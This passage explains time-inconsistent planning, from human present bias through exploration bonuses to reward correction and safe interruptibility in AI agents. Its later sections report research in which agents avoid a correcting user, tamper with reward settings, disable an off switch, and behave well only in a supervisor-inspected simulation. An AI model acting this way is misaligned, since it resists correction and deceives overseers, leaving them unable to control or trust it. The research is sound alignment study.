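where u₀ is the experience of today, δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, a number below 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not today. O'Donoghue and Rabin set δ to 1 and β to one half in their examples, to isolate the effect of the bias.

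In one example, a person goes to the cinema every Saturday but must skip one of the next four films to write a report. The films get better each week, and their values to the person are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week the person writes it. Someone without present bias writes it in the first week and misses the worst film.

A naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week, which is 2.5, and puts the report off. The comparison is 5 against 4 in the second week and 8 against 6.5 in the third, so the person delays twice more and misses the best film. A sophisticated person foresees the delay in the third week. In the second week, this person therefore compares losing 5 now with losing 13 in the last week, which counts as 6.5, and writes the report. Because the person knows in the first week that they will write it in the second,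 they can delay once without much harm.

O'Donoghue and Rabin then use the same films and numbers, but the person now has a free ticket for just one film. Someone without present bias waits for the best film. The naive person intends to wait too, but goes a week early, in the third week, because 8 now is more than half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees that they would do the same, so they would rather go in the second week, because 5 is more than half of 8. They foresee that too, so they go in the first week and see the worst film, because 3 is more than half of 5.

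| Person | Report: film missed | Ticket: film seen |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 (week 1) | 13 (week 4) |
| Naive | 13 (week 4) | 8 (week 3) |
| Sophisticated | 5 (week 2) | 3 (week 1) |

Foresight can also make a person do an unpleasant task too early. In a third example, writing a paper on Friday is worth 12 but means missing a basketball game worth 3. Writing it on Saturday or Sunday is worth 18 but means missing a football game, worth 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is the best day overall, but when Saturday comes, a present-biased person would put the paper off until Sunday. A sophisticated person foresees this and writes it on Friday.

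Lattimore and Hutter write that the game-theoretic policy may greatly reduce the loss from very inconsistent weights. The report supports this, but the ticket is a counterexample. By the person's evaluation in the first week, the sophisticated choice is worth 3 and the naive outcome is worth 4 (half of 8). The naive person trusts a plan that will fail, but still does better because it fails late.

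Even a mild bias can cause a large loss. If no reward or cost can exceed X, the most a person can lose by bad timing is 2X. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, when costs come first, naive people can lose amounts arbitrarily close to this maximum however near β is to 1, while the losses of sophisticated people shrink to zero as β approaches 1. When rewards come first, the results for the two groups are reversed. They warn against taking these extremes literally, because a little uncertainty about one's later choices might limit how far the backward reasoning unravels, and naive people may eventually learn that they procrastinate. But they add that people can know they are generally too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

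### Tasks with many steps

Most real tasks have several stages and more than one route to the end. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014), the computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren modelled them as task graphs, in which points are stages of the task and arrows are actions with costs. At each point, the agent counts the cost of the next action in full and multiplies all later costs, and the final reward, by β. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest total cost under this weighting, then calculates again. It gives up if that total is higher than the weighted reward.

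*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the model with an engineer, Bob, who has to build a system for analysing documents. His β is one half, so the reward of 36 that his team lead, Alice, has promised him looks like 18. Alice wants a full evaluation of the system. The route that includes it has three steps that take 10 units of effort each, which looks like 10 + 20/2 = 20 to Bob, so he would refuse it. A simplified route with steps of 10, 8 and 8 units looks like 18. Bob takes a shortcut with steps of 10, 2 and 10 units, because it looks like only 16.

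Alice removes the shortcut and adds a link, with a cost of 1, from the first stage of the simplified route to the thorough one. Bob sets out on the simplified route. After one step, finishing it appears to cost 8 + 8/2 = 12, while crossing over and doing the full evaluation appears to cost 1 + 20/2 = 11. He therefore abandons his plan and completes the evaluation Alice wanted, at a total cost to him of 31, although he would have turned down the direct thorough route at 30.

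Belova and colleagues prove that computing the smallest set of such changes is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist, even for graphs with a very simple structure. The computation becomes practical when the graph resembles a tree and its routes have few different total costs.

*Time-inconsistent planning* (2018), a later version of Kleinberg and Oren's paper, reports that a present-biased agent can expend far more effort than necessary only if the graph contains a large "procrastination" structure. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) confirmed in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* that the worst case is the pattern the economist George Akerlof described, in which small losses from daily delay accumulate.

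Recent work has moved from β to δ. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2025) point out that most studies of task graphs fix δ at 1, so that a reward in 5 days counts the same as one in 365 days. They study a related task in which an agent must make a set amount of progress before a deadline, such as 30 hours of exercise in a month, and doing a lot in one period is more burdensome than spreading out the same effort.

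A hypothetical example shows how such an agent can start a task and then quit. It needs three hours of progress in two days, and the effort of each day is the square of the hours worked. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, a reward of 7 that arrives after the second day is worth 3.5 to the agent on both days. On the first day, its best plan is to work one hour now and two tomorrow. It values the effort at 1 + 4/2 = 3, which is less than 3.5, so it starts. On the second day, the remaining two hours count in full as 4, which is more than 3.5, so it gives up, and whoever offered the reward gets an hour of work without having to give the reward.

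Akagi and Kurashima call a reward of this kind exploitative, and find that it is most effective when β is small and δ is large. They prove that for any δ there is a threshold for β below which some combinations of goal and reward make the agent quit midway. Above the threshold, the agent either never starts or always finishes. A smaller δ makes quitting more likely, although an agent with exponential discounting alone never quits midway. Studies that fix δ at 1 may therefore misjudge which agents will give up.

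### From shifting weights to a learned reward

A reward predictor changes the rewards but not the weights on the time steps. Because a plan's value depends only on each reward multiplied by its weight, doubling the reward for vacuuming the hallway affects the household robot's choice exactly as doubling the weight of the step at which it would vacuum there. An agent that ignores future changes to its learned reward can therefore lose as much as the agent that never collects, if the predicted rewards keep changing in the wrong direction.

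Present bias reliably shifts preferences toward delay. Every Saturday, the effort of writing the report due that day seems greater than it did beforehand, because the shift depends only on the date. New data for a reward predictor need not arrive on a schedule, and they usually concern something specific, such as hallways, rather than whatever is due that day.

This regularity also makes foresight possible. The game-theoretic policy requires the agent to know its weights at every later age, and it can calculate them if it has a formula for them. An agent with a reward predictor can at best assign probabilities to its later scores, because they depend on answers that people have not yet given.

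The remedies differ too, because the alcoholic who empties his bottles in the morning has no reason to think he will judge better in the evening, while a reward predictor's updated score usually rests on more evidence than the old one. An agent that bound itself to its first estimate, or gave that estimate permanent control as Pitis's method does with the first day's weights, would be consistent but would never benefit from what people told it afterwards.

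## Exploration bonuses that shrink as the agent learns

An exploration bonus is extra reward for visiting states that are new to the agent or that it predicts badly, so it shrinks as the agent learns. Unlike a reward predictor's scores, it changes because of what the agent itself does. Designers add a bonus when the task alone gives reward too rarely. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) describes the Atari game Pitfall, which has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms and takes off points for many actions. Programs without a bonus learned to stand still or to pace back and forth near the start.

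### Two kinds of bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give a common formula:

bonus = c/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, and c sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. A stricter version gives a bonus of 1 for the first visit and none afterwards.

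Other programs use prediction error. The agent guesses what it will observe next, and a worse guess earns a larger bonus. Burda, Storkey and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, call this curiosity and tested it in 54 environments with no other reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse one version:

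bonus = −log₂ q(o)

Here q(o) is the probability the predictor assigned to observation o before it arrived. An observation with a probability of one quarter earns 2, and one with a probability of one earns nothing.

Suppose the household robot keeps looking into a cellar that always looks the same. Its predictor initially gives four possible views equal probability. After n looks, it gives the real view a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). The last column of the table is for a screen that shows one of four pictures at random.

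| Visit | Count bonus, cellar (c = 1) | Prediction-error bonus, cellar | Prediction-error bonus, random screen (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.32 | about 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.81 | about 2 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 | about 2 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 | about 2 |

The screen keeps its bonus because the predictor can learn that the pictures are equally likely, but never which one comes next.

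A shrinking bonus can make a change-ignoring agent time-inconsistent without doing any harm. Suppose that each day the robot can look around the attic, look around the cellar, or do some laundry for a reward of 0.3. On day 1, both rooms have a count bonus of 1. The robot scores all later days with these bonuses, so it plans to explore forever. But after 11 visits to each room, another visit would earn only 1/√12, or about 0.29, so on day 23 the robot does the laundry, even though its plan from day 1 was to visit one of the rooms again after the same history. The robot has lost nothing, because a robot that knew how the bonuses shrink would also have collected the larger ones first and switched to laundry on day 23.

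### Leaving a frontier

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a problem with shrinking bonuses that they call detachment. They treat the bonus as a resource that the agent uses up. In their example, an agent starts each episode (each attempt at the task) between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then by chance tries the east maze and explores all of it. It has already used up the bonuses on the path to the unexplored half of the west maze, so nothing leads it back.

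Suppose each maze is a corridor in which the agent can only move forward, with 20 rooms in the west and 10 in the east. The first visit to a room gives a bonus of 1, later visits give nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. At first, the west corridor is worth 8.78 and the east corridor 6.51, so the agent goes west. It dies after ten rooms. In the next episode, the ten west rooms it visited give no bonus, and the ten beyond them are worth only 2.27 because they are far away. The agent now goes east, although with its original bonuses it would have gone west again. It is therefore time-inconsistent by the definition used here.

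The agent becomes detached only if it also forgets what it learned about the west corridor. Once it has explored the east corridor, the west is worth 2.27 and the east nothing, so an agent with a complete map would go back. But a neural network that trains for a long time on the east corridor may lose what it learned about the west, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The agent must then rediscover a route that no longer gives any bonus along the way. A survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), likewise attributes detachment to a distant bonus combined with forgetting.

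The program Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, so it doesn't rely on the agent's memory. It chooses a state from the archive, returns there without random actions, and only then explores. It needs no bonus on the way back. In 2019, it averaged over 43,000 points on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the best programs with bonuses had averaged about 11,500. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) reports an average of 6,954 points on Pitfall, where no earlier program had scored any points under the same test conditions.

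These scores do not prove that detachment held the earlier programs back. Go-Explore could return to a state by restoring a saved copy of the game, which is a large advantage in itself. It also addresses a second problem, "derailment", in which random exploratory actions divert an agent from a long route before it reaches the frontier.

The most direct evidence in the 2020 paper concerns derailment. In a task where a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf, an agent with a count bonus found no reward in a billion frames. It got both grippers around the object in all 20 runs, but in 18 of them it did so at most a tenth as often as it touched the object. The grasping states still carried some of the highest bonuses, so the agent had an incentive to return to them but could not reliably repeat the movement. Ecoffet and colleagues present detachment as a hypothesis.

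### Bonuses that grow back

Letting bonuses recover while the agent is elsewhere is an obvious remedy for detachment, but Ecoffet and colleagues object that the same process could then repeat endlessly. A bonus that falls during a visit and recovers afterwards follows the same pattern as the evaluations of the man who keeps cancelling his dentist appointment.

Suppose the robot's bonus for the attic or the cellar is 1 if it spent the previous day elsewhere and 0.5 if it was already there. Each room also has a sorting job that takes two days in a row and gives a reward of 0.6 on the second day. If the robot leaves after one day, it has to start the job over. The discount factor is 0.9.

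On day 1, the robot goes to the attic and plans to finish the job there. On day 2, it would earn 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 by finishing and only 1 by going to the cellar. But it assumes that the cellar's bonus will stay at 1, so it expects to earn 1.6 on its second day there. It therefore values moving to the cellar permanently at 12.84 in total, and finishing the attic job before moving at 12.66, so it abandons the attic job. On day 3, the attic's bonus is back at 1 and the cellar's is down to 0.5, so the robot abandons the cellar job too. It changes rooms every day, earns 1 each time and never finishes a job. If it finished each job before moving on, it would earn 1 and 1.1 on alternate days.

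The robot would waste much less time if the bonuses recovered only at the end of the week. It would lose one day in the attic, but on day 3 neither room would have a fresh bonus, so it would stay in the cellar and finish. An agent may keep changing its mind indefinitely if its bonuses recover, but it eventually stops if they only shrink.

Researchers have nevertheless used bonuses that recover. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) based the bonus on the agent's recent experience so that the agent would keep revisiting every state in its environment. This makes the agent less likely to abandon a frontier permanently. Whether such a bonus creates a cycle like the robot's depends on how quickly it recovers compared with how long the work takes.

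### Agents that watch a screen

*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, a Google post by Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), describes an agent searching a maze for a valuable item. The maze contains a television, and the agent has a remote control that switches it to a random channel. An agent with a prediction-error bonus would eventually stay in front of the television forever, because it can never predict the next channel. Savinov and Lillicrap compare this to procrastination.

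The comparison does not fit the definition used here. In the earlier example, the household robot would earn about 2 per day from a random screen and 0.3 from the laundry. On day 1, it would plan to watch the screen every day, and it would carry out that plan, so its plans are consistent even though its reward function is bad. It would not be putting the laundry off, because it would never intend to do it.

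In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues studied a similar problem in randomly generated 3D mazes. Their agents saw only images and could move, turn or fire a gadget that was useless for the task. The researchers compared an agent without a bonus, one with a prediction-error bonus and one with a new bonus based on memory. The memory-based method stores observations from the current episode and gives a bonus only when a neural network estimates that the present view is more than a few steps from all of them. It clears the memory after each episode. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

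| Test | No bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Memory-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, goal far from the start | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| Area covered, no goal | 191 | 72 | 475 |
| Area covered, no goal and no firing | 217 | 87 | 492 |
| Reward, goal sometimes near the start | 27.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| The same, with 30 random pictures | 8.5 | 6.9 | 13.1 |

The agent with the prediction-error bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Without a goal, it covered less than half as much of the maze as the agent with no bonus. Removing the gadget it fired barely helped. Savinov and colleagues suspect the agent then stayed close to walls with varied textures, where small movements changed its view most.

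In the last test in the table, a picture of an animal filled a quarter of the agent's view, and the agent had an extra action that replaced the picture with a random one. The agent with no bonus also did much worse, so the pictures must have interfered with learning in some way besides attracting the agent. The agent with the memory-based bonus did best, but its score still fell by half.

One result may involve a real change of plan. During training without a goal, the area covered by the agent with the prediction-error bonus first rose and then fell. Perhaps the bonus for new places wore off while firing continued to bring reward, so the agent abandoned exploration it would otherwise have continued. But the curve would look much the same if the agent had taken a while to discover that firing brought high reward, so area alone cannot show whether the agent's evaluation changed.

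### Making the counts part of the state

Creus Castanyer and colleagues keep the reward function fixed by adding the agent's visit counts to its state, a method they call SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration). If the agent sees only the room it is in, the same room gives different rewards on different days. If it also sees its visit counts, the formula c/√N(s) gives the same reward whenever the room and the counts are the same. The counts are now the part of the state that changes as the agent explores, and they follow a simple rule that adds one to the count of the room the agent has just entered.

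The remedy restores consistency if the agent discounts exponentially, because the agent now uses the same reward function at every step. The robot with the sorting jobs only needs to remember which room it was in yesterday. On day 1, it can then work out that the cellar's bonus will drop after one day there. It plans to finish each job before changing rooms, and has no reason to change that plan later. Pitis used the same idea when he let an agent store one extra number for each of its objectives.

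In principle, the method works for any bonus whose changing part the agent can observe and update step by step. For prediction-error bonuses, the changing part includes all the weights of the predictor's neural network, which may number in the millions.

Even simple counts can make the set of states very large. A robot in a five-room flat has five states if it tracks only its location. If it also tracks a count from 0 to 9 for every room, it has 500,000 (5 × 10⁵), and it may never see most of them during training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues rely on neural networks to generalise across such states, hypothesising that networks do this better than they cope with a shifting reward. Their agents need a second network to process the counts. In games with image observations, they used a more general bonus, whose changing part is a 512 × 512 matrix.

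They tested the method in mazes of 32 by 32 squares and in several larger environments. In one maze, the agent had to perform 75 coordinated actions to reach the only reward. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score, but only when they were given the counts, even though one had a built-in memory and could in theory have learned to count for itself. The researchers also gave trained agents a false record that marked every square but one as visited. The agents headed for the remaining square, so they were evidently using the counts to choose where to go.

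Results on a harder task, DeepSea, were mixed. The agent moves down a square grid and receives the main reward only if it ends in the far corner. The comparison method, DeRL, trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. With the learning algorithm DQN, SOFE averaged 0.70 against DeRL's 0.40 on a grid of size 20, and 0.42 against 0.10 on size 30. On size 14, DeRL did better, averaging 0.95 against SOFE's 0.78. With two other algorithms, SOFE had no clear advantage. These experiments show that agents often explore better when they can see what determines their bonus. This fits the theory, but the experiments did not measure consistency, since none of them counted abandoned plans.

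An agent can also be perfectly consistent and still explore badly. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off a display of random digits and colours, or keep the display and never get the answer. They prove that, for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total count bonus skips the inspection. These policies take the whole history into account, so they already account for changes in the reward. The surprise formula −log₂ q(o) leads to the same choice under any exponential discount factor. Adding the counts to the state would not help, because the bonus rewards variety and the display offers more of it.

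### Recent bonuses and language models

Newer methods try to avoid rewarding noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases the bonus on learning progress instead of prediction error, so a random screen should stop producing a bonus once the agent has nothing more to learn from it. In one experiment, the bonus faded as the agent finished exploring an area and jumped when the agent reached a new one after about 20 million steps. But because this bonus still changes as the agent learns, an agent that ignores the changes can be time-inconsistent.

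Several papers from 2025 adapt bonuses to language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning. Counting is difficult because a model rarely writes the same solution twice. *CDE* (2025) describes trying to sort numerical summaries of the model's reasoning into a grid and counting how many fell into each cell. The summaries did not separate different kinds of reasoning well enough, so the final method uses the model's own measure of novelty. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes a bonus from the model's internal activations, using a formula that generalises visit counts.

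Noise is a problem for language models too. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that a bonus given too freely would encourage aimless exploration. The method therefore limits the size of the bonus and leaves some text out of the calculation. For example, Python code earns no bonus when the model is solving mathematics problems without tools, since the code does not affect the answer.

When training computes a bonus from finished answers, the bonus changes only between answers, so it cannot make the model abandon a solution halfway through. It could still shift training away from a promising kind of reasoning before the model has mastered it, much as an agent leaves a half-explored maze. The remedy of Creus Castanyer and colleagues would require showing the model a record of the reasoning it had already tried, and that record would be much harder to summarise than the visit counts for a maze.

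## A robot whose reward is corrected midway

An exploration bonus changes with what the agent has seen, but a person can also change an agent's reward function directly, in the middle of a task. Everitt and Hutter study this case in a small grid where a robot pushes rocks and diamonds, and its reward at each step depends on how many of each are in a goal area. In the 2021 version of their paper, written with Kumar and Krakovna, the robot starts with a reward for rocks, although the user wants diamonds. If the robot visits the user, the user corrects the reward function to favor diamonds. A current-reward agent may therefore carry rocks to the goal area and later take them out.

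### Two ways to plan

In an invented 12-step version of the grid, the robot's behavior depends on its planning procedure. The goal area has room for two objects. At each step, the robot earns 1 undiscounted point for every object there that its reward function favors. It can deliver a first rock at step 2. The short route to a second rock crosses the user's square at step 3 and allows delivery at step 4, while a detour around the user delays delivery until step 6.

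A rock delivered at step 2 earns 11 points, one at every step from 2 to 12. The second rock adds 9 points by the short route or 7 by the detour. But on the short route, the robot's reward is also corrected, so that it now favors diamonds. It then ignores the second rock, puts a diamond in the free place at step 6, removes the first rock at step 7 to make room, and delivers another diamond at step 9. If it had gone straight to the user at step 1, it could have delivered the two diamonds at steps 4 and 6.

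| Course of events | Points if rocks count | Points if diamonds count |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, if no correction followed | 20 | 0 |
| Short route, with the correction | 5 | 11 |
| Detour around the user | 18 | 0 |
| Straight to the user at step 1 | 0 | 16 |

The 2019 version of the paper gives a planning procedure for each kind of agent. The change-ignoring agent simulates every policy, adds up the points under its present reward function, and takes the first action of the best policy. It repeats this at every step. Even when the simulation shows the robot crossing the user's square, the agent still scores all later steps for rocks and assumes that its later selves will go on collecting them. It expects 20 points from the short route and 18 from the detour, so it takes the short route.

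At step 3 the user corrects the reward function. At step 4 the robot runs the same procedure with the new function and sets off for a diamond, although its original plan was to deliver the second rock. It ends with 11 points for diamonds, 5 fewer than if it had gone to the user first, because it spent time on a rock that it later had to remove.

The change-foreseeing agent plans backwards from the last step. For every arrangement of the grid at step 12 and each reward function it might have by then, it finds and stores the action that reward function favors. It then moves to step 11 and uses the stored actions to predict what would follow each action there. It continues until it reaches the present.

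By the time it has worked back to step 4, the robot has two plans for every arrangement of the grid, one for each reward. It would deliver the second rock if rewarded for rocks, or fetch a diamond and later remove the first rock if rewarded for diamonds. At step 3 it still has the reward for rocks, so it scores both outcomes by that reward. If it crosses the user's square, the first rock will earn only 4 more points before its later self removes it, while the detour will earn 17. It therefore takes the detour, never receives the correction and finishes with two rocks in the goal area, where the user wanted diamonds.

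This robot completes its plan, but only because it has kept its reward function from changing. If there were no detour, it would even give up the second rock to avoid the user. It would then keep the 11 points from the first rock, whereas visiting the user would reduce its total to 5.

A standard reinforcement learning agent uses a third procedure. It scores each future step with the reward function that will be in force at that step, so whether it seeks or avoids correction depends on which reward function gives more reward. In the example, it would value the short route at 1 + 11 = 12, going straight to the user at 16 and the detour at 18, so it would also avoid the user. But if each diamond earned 2 points per step, going straight to the user would be worth 32, and the robot would do that instead.

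That becomes dangerous when the agent can change the reward function itself. In the 2019 version, two squares in the grid hold the reward settings, and stepping on one switches its setting between +1 and −1. The robot starts with the settings the user wants, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. A standard agent earns the most by switching the setting for rocks to +1 and filling the goal area with rocks as well as diamonds.

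### Why foresight leads to self-protection

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents have an incentive to preserve their reward functions. Everitt and Hutter reconstruct the argument as a causal chain. The robot's present action can affect its next reward function. That function determines the robot's next action, which changes the grid. The present reward function then scores the result.

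The rock-collecting robot's future reward function matters to it only because a later self that favors diamonds will remove the rocks. The change-ignoring agent does not account for this effect, because it predicts that its later selves will collect rocks whatever their reward function is. It therefore expects to gain nothing by protecting the function or tampering with it.

Everitt and Hutter also describe a grid in which the expert and the fool from the earlier example chase the robot to give it feedback. A change-foreseeing robot at first runs from both. Once either catches it, it runs only from the other, because it defends its current reward function whether or not that function is right.

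### Three assumptions

These results hold only if the agent can apply its current reward function to states it has not visited, which is usually possible when the function is a computer program. Many agents that plan with a model of the world instead learn to predict rewards from the rewards they have received. If such a robot accidentally walks over the squares with the reward settings a few times, its model may learn to predict high rewards afterward, and the robot may then plan to step on those squares again. It therefore has an incentive to tamper with the settings, although its method looks much like that of a current-reward agent.

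Another assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This can fail when others can read the function. Everitt and Hutter mention open-source game theory, which studies agents that can inspect each other's code. Such an agent may need to change its reward function to make a good contract. For example, a trader might hand over rocks only to a robot whose code heavily rewards keeping promises. Even a change-ignoring robot would then have a reason to rewrite its reward function, because the benefit would come from the trader and not from its own later choices.

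Finally, the current reward function must score only the state of the grid, not the reward function the robot will have later. If a designer gave the robot points today for having generous reward settings tomorrow, it would try to make the settings generous. It would do this even if it ignored the effect on its later choices, because the change itself would earn points.

### What each design gives up

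AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two degrees of corrigibility. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to update it, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. It also has an incentive to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user may plausibly object to later.

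The change-ignoring agent is only weakly corrigible, because it neither avoids nor seeks out a user who would correct it. In the example, it accepts the correction because the user happens to stand on its shortest route. If the other route had been shorter, it would have gathered rocks to the end, as the change-foreseeing robot did.

The change-foreseeing agent avoids wasted work, but it also resists correction, because it predicts that its later self will undo what it is doing now and counts that as a loss under its present reward function. The change-ignoring agent doesn't predict this loss and so has no reason to resist, but it can't avoid work that it will later undo. Adjusting how much the agent foresees cannot solve both problems as long as the agent scores the future with its current reward function. Agents designed to treat a correction as information about what the user wanted all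 along can plan for updates without resisting them.

For Everitt and Hutter, the choice of design depends on the reward function. If the function is already right, a change-foreseeing agent has the advantage of protecting it from accidents and hackers. If it comes from a reward predictor that still needs feedback, they consider the choice much easier and favor the change-ignoring agent, because an agent that protects its first estimate will try to stop people from supplying more data.

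The change-ignoring agent would launch the unstoppable diamond-making process described earlier, which is one objection to it. The change-foreseeing agent would do no better, since it also scores the future with its current reward function. It might even find the process more attractive, because the diamonds would keep coming after a correction.

Everitt and Hutter suggest training the reward model first and also using recursive reward modeling, in which previously trained agents help the user evaluate the next one. This help makes the user better at training the reward model and the new agent less able to take control from the user.

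Another objection is that the agent would give up a correct reward function for a trivial gain. Suppose the user in the 12-step example really does want rocks, and the square on the short route contains a faulty cable instead of the user. Stepping on the cable switches the robot's reward from rocks to diamonds. The change-ignoring robot steps on it anyway, because it expects 20 points from the short route and 18 from the detour. Its later self then removes the first rock, and the user gets rocks worth 5 points instead of 18.

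Everitt and Hutter answer that the reward function can discourage such behavior. If the robot lost 3 points for stepping on the cable, the short route would be worth 17, and the robot would take the detour. They leave open whether designers can specify such penalties reliably in more complex environments, and suggest that experiments may be the best way to find out. A designer has to know about the cable to penalize stepping on it, and must not apply the same penalty to the user's square, or the robot will avoid the user too.

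An agent can also ignore some changes, such as those to its reward function, but foresee and plan for others, such as those in its own beliefs. The designer still has a problem when a user and a hacker can change the same component. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent can generally combine self-protection with corrigibility only if it can recognise which changes come from the user.

### When people override a learning agent

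The two planning procedures assume that the agent has a model of its environment. Many agents have no such model and learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Whether these agents behave as if they foresaw changes depends on a detail of how they learn. Researchers have studied this by overriding the agent's actions rather than correcting its reward function. The two interventions raise a similar question because, in both, the agent's later actions may not be the ones its present evaluation favors.

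*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time when the robot goes outside, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the person only meant to keep it out of the rain.

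Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, they adjust the estimate for the last action towards the reward it earned plus the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while Sarsa uses the value of the one the agent actually performs, even if a person forced it.

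The smallest example has two states and a discount factor of one half. The agent can stay in the safe state and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. Or it can move to the other state for a reward of 1 and keep earning 1 per step, for a discounted total of 2. But a person may interrupt it there and force it to take an action that earns nothing.

Suppose the table gives the best action in the other state a value of 2 and the forced action a value of 1. Q-learning always values moving there at 1 + 2/2 = 2. Sarsa computes the same value when nobody interrupts, but 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 when somebody does. If people interrupt half the time, the average is 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying in the safe state. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the safe state, where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning keeps moving to the other state however often people interrupt it there.

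Q-learning thus resembles the change-ignoring agent, since it evaluates each step as if it will be free to choose the best action at the next. Sarsa resembles the change-foreseeing agent, although it learns from past interruptions instead of predicting them from a model. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions. They also show that Sarsa does the same after a small change, which they call "Safe Sarsa": it updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action a person forced on it.

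The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so interruptions cannot always take effect while it is learning. The probability that one does must approach 1 gradually. Under one schedule that satisfies the proofs, 1 − 1/log t, the agent would still disregard about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this result as a counterexample to the fear, which they trace partly to Omohundro, that a sufficiently intelligent agent will resist being shut down.

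In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested these ideas in two small grids adapted from work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, the agent passes a square on its way to a goal where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time. The agent can prevent this by first detouring to a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but the environment then replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones, most of which lead away from the goal.

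The researchers trained four algorithms. Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa. The fourth, an evolution strategy, varies whole policies and favors those that collect more total reward, without using individual steps.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

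No algorithm did what a designer would want in both grids, because each one disabled the off switch or drank the whisky. The two designs in the rocks-and-diamonds grid fail in the same two ways, since one protects itself from the user as well as from accidents and the other from neither.

Langlois and Everitt report that all training runs of a given algorithm ended with the same behavior, but the main text describes 15 runs of 100 million steps, while the appendix describes 10 runs of 10 million. The result for Virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch is also less stable than the table suggests. Late in training, individual runs alternated between disabling the off switch and leaving it alone, which the researchers attribute to a fixed learning rate.

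The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on whether the update uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose next or the action that really follows. Leike and colleagues, who had found the same difference earlier, suspected that it depended on whether an algorithm learns "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the policy it is currently following. Everitt and Hutter also suggested in 2019 that on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa may naturally take changes into account. But in the experiments, Virtual Sarsa behaved like Q-learning even though it is on-policy too.

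Ordinary Sarsa also accounts for only some overrides. It includes those at later steps but ignores any override of the action it is choosing now. The evolution strategy accounts for both. In a third environment, it earned the most reward by learning to behave well only in the simulation that its supervisor inspected.

A designer can get the desired behavior in both grids by deciding which changes to the agent's actions the algorithm should treat as part of the environment. In Whisky-Gold, the agent normally records the random action it performed. If it recorded the action it had intended, the stumbling would look like part of the environment, and Langlois and Everitt expect that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would then learn to avoid the whisky. Both algorithms could still treat the off switch as an override and leave it alone. But the designer has to sort the changes this way before training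 begins.

These results do not directly apply to a robot whose reward function changes, because in both grids the rewards stayed the same and only the actions were overridden. If a Q-learning robot learned from the points it received in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, and could see which reward function was active, it would learn both the value of rocks before a correction and the value of diamonds after it. It would then behave like the standard agent, which goes to the user or stays away depending on which reward function yields more points. To make it ignore corrections, a designer would also have to score its later steps with the reward function it had at the start of each plan.

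## An agent that plans for what it will learn

A current-reward agent drops its plans because it evaluates future steps with a reward estimate it will have replaced by the time it reaches them. Everitt and Hutter describe several designs that avoid this by having the agent account for its future learning when it plans. All of them make the agent consistent, but some let it gain by influencing what it learns.

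### Scoring a future with its own data

The simplest of these designs uses a dynamic reward function, which scores a possible future with the reward predictor as it would stand after the data that arrive in that future:

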